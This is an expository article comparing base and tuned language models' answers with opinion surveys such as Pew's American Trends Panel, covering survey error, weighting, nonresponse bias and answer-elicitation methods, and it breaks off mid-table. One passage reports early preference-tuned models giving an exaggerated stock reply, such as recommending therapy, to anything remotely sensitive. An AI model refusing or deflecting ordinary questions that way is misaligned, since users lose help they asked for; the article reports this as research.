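# Whose Opinions Language Models Reproduce: Base and Fine-Tuned Models Compared with Opinion Surveys

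## Base models, tuned models and opinion surveys

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat assistants built on such models answer questions about politics, religion and family life, and since the early 2020s researchers have used opinion surveys to find out whose views those answers resemble. They put a survey's questions to a model and compare its answers with people's answers. Some researchers make the same comparison because they hope to use models as cheap stand-ins for respondents. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) lists pre-testing a questionnaire before a large survey as one such use. Several studies also compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, since the two versions can answer the same question very differently.

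### One question, two sets of answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, a panel of US adults that the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. One question is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Respondents can choose one of four answers, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", or refuse. The human result is the weighted share of respondents who chose each answer, and the model's result is the probability it gives each answer. Both are answer distributions, four numbers that add up to 100%, so a researcher can compare them directly.

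*Speak vs. Know* points out that a high match score concerns only the shape of the distribution. Suppose that 40% of American adults choose "A great deal" and 38% choose "A fair amount", while the model reverses those two figures and matches the other two exactly. Almost any measure of resemblance would rate this an excellent match, showing that the model spreads its probability much as American adults spread their answers to this question in this wording. But a chatbot that always gave its most likely answer would say "A fair amount", which is not the most common human answer.

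The match also wouldn't show that the model is right about anyone in particular, because errors about different groups can cancel. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) had models fill in missing answers from a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton, and found that large errors in opposite directions could average out to nearly zero. The models' predictions were too low for the most vulnerable respondents. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) separates three properties that a single match score combines: predicting individuals' answers, reproducing the spread of answers, and reproducing how answers vary with characteristics such as age and region. On data from the Eurobarometer, a large multi-country European survey, the model-generated samples predicted individuals' answers less well than supervised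 statistical methods did, but some of the samples preserved more of the spread.

A match is also not evidence that the model has an opinion about guns. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" only for brevity. They think the answers reflect the people who helped make the model.

### How a model comes to have probabilities over answers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model's vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). In training, the program assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next in a passage, then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, unrelated to survey weights) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. If half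 of the passages of some kind continue one way and half another, the program does best by giving each continuation a probability of one half, so one might expect a base model to reflect some of the spread of opinion in its training text.

To get a survey answer from a model, a researcher writes out the question with its lettered options and stops where the answer letter should come. Suppose the model gives the four opinion letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.24, 0.04 and 0.02, gives 0.05 to the letter for "Refused", and spreads the other 0.35 over tokens that are not answers. Santurkar and colleagues discard that 0.35 and set the refusal aside for a separate comparison. They then divide each opinion letter's probability by the sum of the four, 0.60, which gives an answer distribution of 50%, 40%, 7% and 3%. This distribution describes which letter would come next in a document that looks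 like this one, and it may depend a good deal on whether the document looks like a questionnaire, an exam or a news report.

Base models make poor assistants because they continue a text and may not respond to it, so developers train them further. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain that developers usually train a model first on a very large general body of text, then on more specific datasets for tasks such as answering questions.

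Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler kind of further training. Developers collect example prompts with written answers of the sort they want, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as it earlier learned to predict text from the web.

Preference tuning uses judgments in place of model answers to copy. It usually runs like this:

1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a judge, often a paid worker, picks the better one.
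2. Developers train a second model on many such choices. This is the reward model. It takes a text and returns a score that, as *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) puts it, reflects human preferences. In the standard design the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first answer: equal scores mean 50%, and a gap of one point means about 73%.
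3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

Next-token training rewards a model for getting proportions right, while preference tuning rewards it for giving answers that a reward model scores highly. This matters for opinion research because if 60 judges in 100 prefer one answer, a model tuned purely for score should give that answer every time, not 60% of the time. Developers normally add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which reduces the effect without removing it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early case in which many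 of the tuned models at one stage gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who voiced any displeasure. The developers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness.

"Tuned model" covers any base model after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or both, and training methods vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares the tuned and base versions of three model families. One family went through preference tuning with human feedback, one through supervised fine-tuning alone, according to its public description, and one through several stages including DPO. The label "base" can also be unreliable. Santurkar and colleagues sorted their nine models by what the vendors had disclosed, and warn that one they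 counted as base may have had some tuning.

### How a survey gets to an estimate

Survey results also come from a process, which survey researchers analyze using a standard framework called total survey error. In this framework, described in *Survey Methodology* (Groves, Fowler and colleagues, 2009), researchers go through a survey step by step and identify what could create a gap between what they wanted and what they got. One chain of steps concerns who answers, and runs from the target population, the people the estimate is meant to describe, to a weighted figure. The other concerns what the answers mean.

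| Step | Error that enters there | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From target population to a list of people | Coverage error | Some of the target population had no chance of inclusion |
| From list to sample | Sampling error | The sample differs from the full list because it leaves people out |
| From sample to respondents | Nonresponse error | Selected people give no answers (unit nonresponse) or skip a question (item nonresponse), and they differ from those who answer |
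| From respondents to estimate | Adjustment error | Weights, which count some respondents more than others to match known population totals, correct badly |
| From idea to question | Lack of validity | The question captures something other than the idea behind it |
| From question to answer | Measurement error | The recorded answer departs from what the designers meant to measure |
| From answer to data file | Processing error | Coding or cleaning alters the answer |

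The standard example of the first chain going wrong is the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which *Representation*, part of the online textbook Bit by Bit, recounts at length. The magazine sent ballots to 10 million Americans and got 2.4 million back. They pointed to a win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, who then won in a landslide. The poll had coverage error because the names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which in the Depression leaned towards wealthier people, who were more likely to favour Landon. It also had nonresponse error, because only 24% of those who received a ballot returned it, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so. There was no sampling error, since the magazine wrote to everyone on its list, so a conventional margin of error would have been tiny and would not have reflected either problem.

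Errors in the second chain are harder to notice. A respondent may fully understand the gun question and still adjust the answer towards what seems respectable. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) group this with failures of memory, as cases where a person cannot or does not want to answer truthfully.

The error at any step can be random or systematic. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* explains the difference with the example of the same survey run 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 estimates is variance, and the distance from their average to the truth is bias. Interviewing more people reduces the variance but not the bias caused by a sampling list that leaves out the poor.

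A survey can represent people it never interviewed because of how it selects respondents. In the ideal case described in *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*, every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and everyone selected takes part. Researchers can then give double weight to someone who had half the usual chance of selection. Bit by Bit's *Who to ask* stresses that no real survey meets this ideal, because lists are incomplete and people refuse. But researchers can still use it as a definite standard for measuring how far a real survey departs from it.

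### Where the comparison with a sample breaks down

Survey researchers select people from a list and question them, but a language model is trained on text from an unknown number of writers. Some people wrote a million words of that text and others wrote none. Sen and colleagues raised a version of this problem for social media studies before anyone was surveying chatbots. If researchers collect posts without tying them to users, they cannot treat the posts as independent reports from an equal number of people. The problem is worse for language models, because training combines the text into a single set of numbers from which no one can separate the individual writers. Without a known chance of selection, researchers cannot compute selection weights. They can measure how far a model's answers lie from the public's, but not how much of the difference comes from coverage error and how much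 from nonresponse. These terms are analogies when applied to models, though often useful ones.

Measurement error also means something different for a model. For a person, survey researchers define it against a true value, the answer an ideal measurement would have recorded. A model's true value is hard to define. One candidate is what the model tells users in ordinary conversation, which researchers can at least check. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) caution that a model's answer to a survey question may not mean what a person's would, even though the question is easy to paste into a prompt.

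The most tempting mistake is to ask a model the same question many times and count each reply as a person. If the model's probability for an answer is 60%, then 1,000 calls will return that answer about 600 times, with a 95% margin of error of three points. That margin covers only the uncertainty about the model's probability, not the gap between the model and human opinion. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) works through a case in which the true human figure is 40% and the model's is 60%. With six simulated answers or fewer, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18, it is so narrow that it misses the human figure, and further answers only narrow it around the wrong one, the same problem the *Literary Digest* poll had with its large, biased sample.

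Huang and colleagues do offer a fix. They take questions that people have already answered, simulate answers to each, and look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human figure about as often as they should. For yes-or-no questions, that number, corrected for some deliberate widening of the intervals, estimates how many real respondents the model is equivalent to. Of the eight tuned models they tried on Pew questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best. The method is sensible, but it needs human data on similar questions, so it cannot eliminate the need for surveys.

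Repeated calls to a model may not be fresh draws. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary respondents by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked it the same question 50 times for each description. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. Each description fits many Americans who disagree with one another, so the answers should vary, even though a single person asked 50 times would repeat herself. The problem also appears outside opinion questions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls.

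*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that simulated respondents' answers cover a narrower range than people's and that their answers to different questions correlate too strongly. A researcher who piloted a study on them would overestimate the effect and then recruit too few real people to detect it.

### Default answers and group prompting

Some of these experiments put the bare question to the model. Others first told it whom to imitate. The two designs answer different questions.

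Default answers are those a model gives when the prompt names no person or group. They help show whose opinions an ordinary user is likely to encounter. Group prompting tells the model to answer as someone with stated characteristics, which tests how well it can imitate. Santurkar and colleagues treat the two separately, as representativeness and steerability. They tried three kinds of group prompt: an earlier survey question already answered with, say, a party affiliation; a short biographical reply in free text; and an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat.

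How closely a model's default answers match public opinion implies little about how well it can imitate a particular kind of person. A model could answer like a liberal graduate by default and still imitate a conservative pensioner fairly well. Another could give answers close to the national average by default and barely change them when told to be someone in particular. Yet people cite studies of both abilities side by side as evidence that models do or do not "represent" the public. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of this literature, found a wide range of methods with inconsistent outcomes, and that it was unclear how the studies relate to one another.

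A researcher can also ask the model to *state* what share of Americans would choose each answer, a task easily mistaken for either of the other two. This tests what the model can report about the public, and a model may do it well even when its own answers differ greatly from the public's. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the distribution directly, about 22% of the answers would have had to change to match Pew's figures, compared with 46% when they pooled the answers of 100 imaginary respondents. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, suspect that much of the conflict in published results comes from confusing these two tasks. In their tests on 59 Pew questions about the economy, base models were better at answering as individuals, and tuned models were generally better at stating the distribution.

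## Whom the reference surveys reach and how they are weighted

Several of the studies described above take their human answers from Pew's American Trends Panel, so any error in the panel's results affects their comparisons with models. If the panel overstates support for a policy by five points, a model that matched the American public exactly would appear to understate support by five points. Pew publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to estimate the size of such errors.

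### How people get into the American Trends Panel

People can join Pew's panel only by invitation. Pew draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's list of home addresses and mails each one a letter and a payment. It asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the person most eager to take part doesn't volunteer instead. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, cite an estimate that the address list covers 90% to 98% of the population. The target population excludes people in institutions such as prisons, and people who speak neither English nor Spanish cannot take part. Before 2018 Pew recruited by dialing random phone numbers, and some of those recruits still answered the survey waves that Santurkar and colleagues used.

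In February 2026 Pew invited 5,854 panelists to a survey, and 5,119 answered, nearly all of them online. That is a response rate of 87%, but it covers only the last step. It leaves out everyone who ignored the original letter, declined to join or dropped out later. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for an August 2026 wave gives the whole path:

| Step | Share who get through |
|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% |
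| Agree to join the panel when invited | 74% |
| Are still active when the wave begins | 40% |
| Answer the wave | 92% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 3.3%, which Pew rounds to a cumulative response rate of 3%, the same as for the February wave. Some of the loss at the third step is deliberate. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) notes that Pew retires panelists from groups it has too many of. Nonresponse at the first step is more worrying because Pew knows the chance that it picked a given address, but not the chance that the person living there would agree to take part.

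The published margin of error for the February wave is 1.6 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have done slightly better. For an answer that half of respondents give, its 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,119) = 0.0137, or 1.37 points.

Dividing 1.6 by 1.37 and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 1.4. The design effect is the factor by which a survey's design and weights inflate the variance of its estimates. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Here it is about 3,750, but it could be anything from 3,500 to 4,000 because Pew rounds the margin of error.

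The margin of error is much larger for small groups. The August wave included 252 people born in 2001 or later, and the margin for them was 7.5 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, those 252 interviews give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 170 people.

### What nonresponse does to an estimate

The margin of error doesn't cover the 97% who are missing. To see what harm they can do, suppose that everyone in the population has some chance of answering if asked, called a response propensity. The bias in an unweighted survey average is then approximately

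bias = covariance of response propensity and opinion / mean response propensity.

The covariance is positive if people who hold the opinion are more likely to answer the survey, and zero if the two are unrelated. If it is zero, even a 3% response rate does not bias the estimate.

If a population splits 50/50 on a policy, and supporters answer surveys at a rate of 4% and opponents at 2%, the mean response propensity is 0.03. With support counted as 1 and opposition as 0, the covariance between propensity and opinion is the mean of their product (0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02) minus the product of their means (0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015), which is 0.005. Dividing this by the mean propensity gives a bias of 0.167, so measured support would be 67% instead of 50%. A direct count gives the same result, since if Pew invited 10,000 such people, 200 supporters and 100 opponents would reply.

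Rates of 40% and 20% would produce the same 67%, because only the ratio matters, so a low response rate does not discredit a survey by itself. A high rate does limit the error, though. If 90% of this population answered, the survey would find 56% in the worst case, with every supporter and 80% of opponents answering. At 3% there is no such limit, and response rates of 3.2% in one group and 2.8% in the other are enough to move the result by more than three points.

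Whether weighting can correct the error depends on why supporters answer more often. Suppose half the population voted at the last election, and 75% of voters but only 25% of nonvoters support the policy. Suppose also that 5% of voters and 1% of nonvoters answer the survey, whatever they think of the policy. As before, 4% of supporters and 2% of opponents then answer, and the raw result is 67% support. But a researcher who knows that half the population voted can give voters less weight and nonvoters more, so that each group makes up half of the weighted sample and the estimate becomes exactly 50%.

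Suppose instead that response in the same population depends on the opinion itself, with supporters answering at 4% and opponents at 2% among voters and nonvoters alike. The raw result is still 67%. Among those who reply, 86% of voters and 40% of nonvoters support the policy, so giving each group half the weight produces an estimate of 63%. This removes about 4 of the 17 points of bias, and the researcher could not detect the other 13 from the data. Weighting works only insofar as the people who answer resemble the people *in the same weighting group* who don't.

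### Raking and its price

Pew has to correct for many characteristics at once, and the usual procedure for this is raking. The idea is easiest to follow with a single characteristic. Suppose half of a sample has a college degree, but only 35% of the population does. Support for a policy is 70% among graduates and 50% among non-graduates, so the unweighted estimate is 60%. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7, and each non-graduate gets a weight of 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3. The weighted estimate is 0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 50% = 57%.

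If the researcher also wants to match the population's age groups, the program multiplies these weights by a second set of factors that correct the age distribution. This usually shifts the education distribution a little, so the program alternates between correcting education and age until both are close enough to their targets. Raking requires only the total for each characteristic, not the number of people in every combination of them. However, a combination such as young graduates can still be far from its correct share unless the researcher makes that combination a target too. Pew does this for several pairs, including education by age and party by race.

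Unequal weights reduce precision. Leslie Kish's standard approximation for the design effect of weighting is the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of the mean weight. In the example that is (0.7² + 1.3²) / 2 = 1.09, so 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 917 equally weighted ones. Pew's design effect is 1.4 because it makes many more corrections and oversamples Asian adults. Pew trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which reduces variance but adds a little bias.

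The targets can also be wrong. Pew takes most of its demographic targets from the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, but it takes those for party, religion and internet use from its own National Public Opinion Reference Survey. People can complete the reference survey online, by phone or on paper, according to Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026). If one party's supporters were more willing to answer the reference survey, the error would pass into every wave that Pew weights to it. Pollsters also choose different targets. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) describes a poll that combines the 2024 election result with a three-year average of Pew's party figures, and the Democrats' lead in that poll depends on the choice of target.

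Pew has weighted the panel on party since 2014, and it now also weights on past presidential vote. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that the addition has a small effect overall and makes some results slightly more Republican. This method is weakened by people misreporting how they voted. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, found that a disproportionate number of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 no longer said they had, especially younger and politically disaffected voters who disliked his performance. A pollster who finds too few Trump voters gives more weight to those who still report voting for him, and they tend to be more loyal to him. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate that this makes a standard poll understate Democrats by one or two points. Pew uses a national voter registry to check panelists' claims that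 they voted, which helps with turnout, but no registry records whom they voted for.

### The other reference surveys

Researchers use other surveys to study trends over decades or opinion in other countries. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972. The American National Election Studies (ANES) interview citizens before and after presidential elections. The World Values Survey (WVS), the European Social Survey (ESS) and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys each use a common questionnaire in many countries.

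| Survey | Coverage | Mode | Response rate | Age of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Trends Panel | US adults outside institutions | Web, a few by phone | 3% cumulative | Many waves a year; Santurkar and colleagues used 2017–2021 |
| GSS | US adults in households | In person until 2018, mostly web in 2021, mixed since | About 60% in 2018, 17% in 2021 | Usually every two years |
| ANES | US citizens of voting age | Web, phone and video in 2020 | About 37% for the new sample in 2020 | Each presidential election |
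| WVS | Adults in more than 60 countries and territories | Mostly in person | Varies widely, not always published | Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 |
| ESS | Residents aged 15 and over in about 30 countries | In person, with web and paper in some countries since 2020 | Target of 70%; actual rates run from under 30% to about 70% | Every two years since 2002 |
| Pew Global Attitudes | Adults in a changing list of countries | Phone or in person; the US part uses the panel | Varies by country | Most years since 2002 |

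The response rates of Pew's panel and the GSS are hard to compare because the panel's 3% includes years of people dropping out, while the GSS approaches a fresh sample each time. By the formula above, a survey with a 17% response rate can also easily be more biased than one with 3%, if the people who answer it are more unusual. The GSS's rate fell to 17% when the pandemic stopped most home visits, so how people answered and what kind of people answered changed in the same year. A difference between the 2018 and 2021 results could come from either of these changes or from a real change in opinion. People also tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer at home than on a web form, so a model's answers might fit one survey better than another on a sensitive question even if the two populations think the same.

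National teams carry out the WVS under common rules. Most countries need at least 1,200 interviews, and teams typically choose districts at random, then households, then one adult in each. Some teams have instead used quotas for the last steps, with interviewers continuing until they have enough people of each age and sex, so no one knows what chance a given person had of being included. Some national files also give every respondent a weight of one, which leaves the sample uncorrected. A ten-point gap between a model and the WVS is therefore stronger evidence in some countries than in others, and pooling the countries hides this difference.

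The ESS has stricter rules, which forbid quotas and do not let interviewers replace people who refuse. It also requires an effective sample of at least 1,500 in all but the smallest countries. In-person surveys save on travel by interviewing several people in the same neighborhood, but neighbors tend to think alike, so these samples are less precise than simple random samples of the same size. With a design effect of 1.5, a survey of 1,200 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 800, and its margin of error is 3.5 points. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys often have about 1,000 respondents per country, and in some countries the early rounds reached mostly city dwellers.

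All of these surveys become dated. A model trained on text from 2026 may give different answers from those collected by the World Values Survey in 2018 because opinion has changed since then, and the comparison alone can't distinguish such a change from a fault in the model.

### Opt-in panels

Many commercial polls draw on volunteers who click on an advertisement or join a website that pays for surveys. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues*, a poll of 1,081 US citizens from December 2025, is a fairly typical example. YouGov selected respondents from its opt-in panel to resemble the adult citizen population, then weighted them on many characteristics, including race, education and past votes. No one knows the chance that a given citizen would be in such a panel, so only the selection and the weights can make the sample representative.

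Mercer and Lau tested how accurate such weighted samples are. In the summer of 2021 they gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three samples came from panels, including the American Trends Panel, that recruit by mail from random addresses. The other three came from opt-in sources. They weighted all six the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks from government data on topics such as health, work and voting. The average error was 2.6 points for the address-based panels and 5.8 points for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30 the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points, and for Hispanic adults they were 3.6 and 10.8.

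The address-based panels made one large, consistent error. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, even though their weights already accounted for volunteering and voter registration. People who join panels are more civically engaged than people who don't, though two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true turnout. I expect this difference in engagement to affect opinion questions too, such as those about trust in institutions or interest in politics. The study can't settle that, because its benchmarks are facts about people's lives, and there are no government records of Americans' opinions on subjects such as guns.

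Mercer and Lau trace much of the opt-in error to bogus respondents, who click through a survey for the reward and tend to answer yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the address-based panels. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points.

Bogus respondents have proved hard to remove from opt-in polls. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. The survey included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station. One in ten claimed to have been there, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four. Removing those people cut the share who said yes to nearly everything from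 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service cut it to 2%, but flagged nearly half the sample. Keeping only people who matched a voter file raised the share to 12%, because many honest respondents had declined to give a name and address.

Bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic, so a researcher who compares a model with the "young adults" in an opt-in sample is partly comparing it with people who may not be young and haven't read the questions. The risk is smaller for the whole adult population. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, accepts in the center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* that opt-in polls can give similar results to random samples on a question like presidential approval. Kennedy adds that random samples can also go badly wrong when pollsters weight them poorly.

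### The 2026 election as an outside check

Elections give pollsters a rare chance to check their estimates against the true answer. In November 2026 the polls were right about the winner but understated the margin. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats led by about 9 points in final national House polls and were projected to win by about 14. Across individual races and the national vote, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. The error varies from one election to another. According to Washington Post figures quoted in Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026), polls overstated Democrats by 4.7 points in 2020, but the systematic error was under one point in 2018 and 2022.

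These errors are in the *margin* between two parties, so they are roughly twice the error in either party's share. A lead of 9 points instead of 14 means the Democratic share was about 2.5 points too low, which is very close to the average error of the address-based panels in the benchmarking study.

*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) notes that Democratic supporters were more likely to take pre-election polls, which on its own would have inflated the Democratic lead. Pollsters knew this and corrected for it. According to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026), nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 were weighted on party or past vote, and the 2026 result raises the question of whether such corrections went too far.

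Morris attributes most of the miss to the models that pollsters use to estimate who will vote. In Morris's own poll, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result, and their recalled 2024 votes matched those of the actual electorate. After the turnout model was applied, the published lead was 12 points. This is decent evidence that the poll had reached the right people, though Morris concedes that this check would miss Trump voters who switched to the Democrats and stopped answering surveys. If Morris is right, the miss should worry users of the American Trends Panel less, since a survey of all adults needs no turnout model, though misremembered votes would still affect it.

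A Kansas poll resembles the 4% and 2% example. In late October the Washington Post and the Schar School polled the state's Senate race, and Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to respond, according to the headline of *WaPo’s KS Poll Blows Up* (2026), a post on the conservative site Twitchy. After weighting, the Democrat Adam Hamilton led 52% to 43%, as Political Wire's *Adam Hamilton Opens Wide Lead in Kansas* (2026) reported. The Post doubted its result but published it anyway, which Talking Points Memo's *Poll-mageddon* praised. Hamilton won, and with 93% of votes counted he led 53% to 44.8%, according to Skinner's *Adam Hamilton beats Roger Marshall, ending Kansas Democrats' drought* (2026). Weighting seems to have corrected for a very lopsided response, though some of the poll's closeness to the vote count must be luck, since its margin of error was 3.9 points on each candidate's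 share.

Elections are a less useful guide to the choice between random and opt-in samples. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five pollsters on up to six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena, who phone a random sample of registered voters, missed the margin by 2.1 points on average. AtlasIntel, which recruits people as they browse the web, missed by 2.4, and YouGov by 4.0. That is too few races to show which of the first two is more accurate. Past vote also predicts present vote very well, so weighting on it can make up for a poor sample in an election poll, but it helps much less with a question about, say, care for elderly parents.

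### How large a gap survey error can explain

If a model and a survey disagree, someone might defend the model by saying that the survey is wrong. We can calculate how unequal the response would have to be for that to be true. Suppose the survey finds 55% support and the true figure is 45%. The odds of support are then 55/45 in the survey and 45/55 in the population. The ratio of these odds is 1.49, so even after weighting, supporters must have been about one and a half times as likely as opponents to be in the sample.

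| Gap | Survey finds | Truth, if the model is right | Required ratio after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 51.5% | 48.5% | 1.13 |
| 5 points | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.22 |
| 10 points | 55% | 45% | 1.49 |
| 20 points | 60% | 40% | 2.25 |

The worst consistent error in the benchmarking study, overstating 2020 turnout by eight or nine points, gives a sense of how large a ratio is plausible. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted, so an error of that size implies that voters were overrepresented relative to nonvoters by a ratio of about 1.5. Some of the error probably comes from people who falsely said they had voted, which would make the true ratio smaller.

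For a national estimate from a panel like Pew's, ten points on a single answer option is therefore a reasonable threshold for treating a gap between model and survey as more than survey error. To account for a larger gap, survey error would have to exceed the largest consistent error that Mercer and Lau found. A gap of three points means very little. Between three and ten points, much depends on the question, and survey estimates about civic life deserve more suspicion than those about diet. For a group of about 250 respondents, sampling error alone can reach 7.5 points, so the threshold should be nearer 15. In opt-in data on young adults, the *average* error was 11 points, so even a 20-point gap may not be due to the model.

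Errors on separate options also add up. If each of four options is off by 2.6 points, about 5% of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. A model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would still appear about 5% wrong. Survey error is far too small to explain the gaps of 22% and 46% that Jang and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

Comparing two models with the same survey removes some of the difficulty, because the survey's error is the same for both, but it can still rank them wrongly when both are close to the survey's result. Suppose the survey finds 55% support and the true figure is 50%. A base model at 51% appears to be four points off and its tuned version at 56% only one point off, although the base model is one point from the true figure and the tuned version is six.

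## Getting survey answers from a model

The way researchers get answers from the model also introduces error into the comparison. The prompt serves as the questionnaire, and both its wording and the way researchers record the reply affect the answer distribution. These choices can matter more than all the survey errors described above.

### Ways of recording an answer

The most common method is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, as in the gun question earlier. This takes one run per question but requires access to those probabilities, which some companies withhold. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes variants in which the researcher allows only the option letters as output, or supplies an opening such as "My answer is" and reads the probabilities after it.

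A second method is to run the prompt many times and count the written answers. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token in proportion to its probability. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, so repeating the prompt shows almost nothing about how probability is spread across the answers. Even at 1, a sample of 50 answers has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points around the model's probability.

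Instead of using answer letters, researchers can also compute the probability of a whole answer string, such as "A great deal", by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This favors shorter answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token answer scores 0.25 and a four-token answer 0.06. Averaging per token removes that difference, but the choice of correction can change which answer scores highest. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) call for testing such methods against what models write.

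Finally, a researcher can ask the model to state a percentage for each option. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports this method, as well as using letter probabilities and having a second program sort free-text answers into the options.

| Method | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probabilities | Works if the prompt looks like a questionnaire awaiting an answer | Possible, but the written reply may not begin with a letter |
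| Repeated written answers | Possible, though some continuations are not answers | Closest to ordinary use, with refusals and hedges |
| Whole answer strings | Works, with a correction for length | Possible, but the reply may contain none of the strings |
| Stated distribution | Usually needs worked examples in the prompt | Works on request |

Researchers can use letter probabilities to compare a base model with its tuned version by the same procedure, but these probabilities are less trustworthy for the tuned version.

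### When the letter and the written answer disagree

Suppose a tuned model usually begins its reply with "I don't have personal opinions", so its first token is "I" with probability 0.97 and A, B, C or D with probabilities 0.020, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.03, gives 67%, 20%, 10% and 3%. These percentages suggest a fairly firm opinion, even though only 3% of the model's replies would begin with any of the four letters.

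Wang and colleagues measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave six tuned models 414 of Pew's questions on public issues, with each question's options in ten orders, and compared the most probable letter with the option chosen in the written reply. They identified that option with a classifier trained on hand-labeled replies, which was 99% accurate on held-out examples. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the two methods gave different answers in 66.2% of cases for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain some of the mismatches, since the smallest model refused 51.4% of the questions, but many had other causes.

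One cause was the example in the prompt, a dummy question with the answer "C" from a template that Santurkar and colleagues had used. When Wang and colleagues used this template, C was the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

Questions with correct answers, unlike opinion questions, can show whether a model's written answers or its letter probabilities are the better record. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its letter probabilities. In five of the six models, written answers to opinion questions also changed less when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust, except where letters and text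 already agreed. Written answers therefore seem the better record for tuned models. The gap may be smaller in today's models, since it shrank with size within the Llama 2 family, but researchers can easily check this for any model whose probabilities they can read.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting answers from tuned models that had been told to answer for a group, such as Democrats. The researchers read the letter probabilities, had the model write a string of 30 answers, or asked it for percentages. The table gives the share of answers that would have to change to match the human group, averaged over three sets of questions.

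| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 written answers | Stated percentages |
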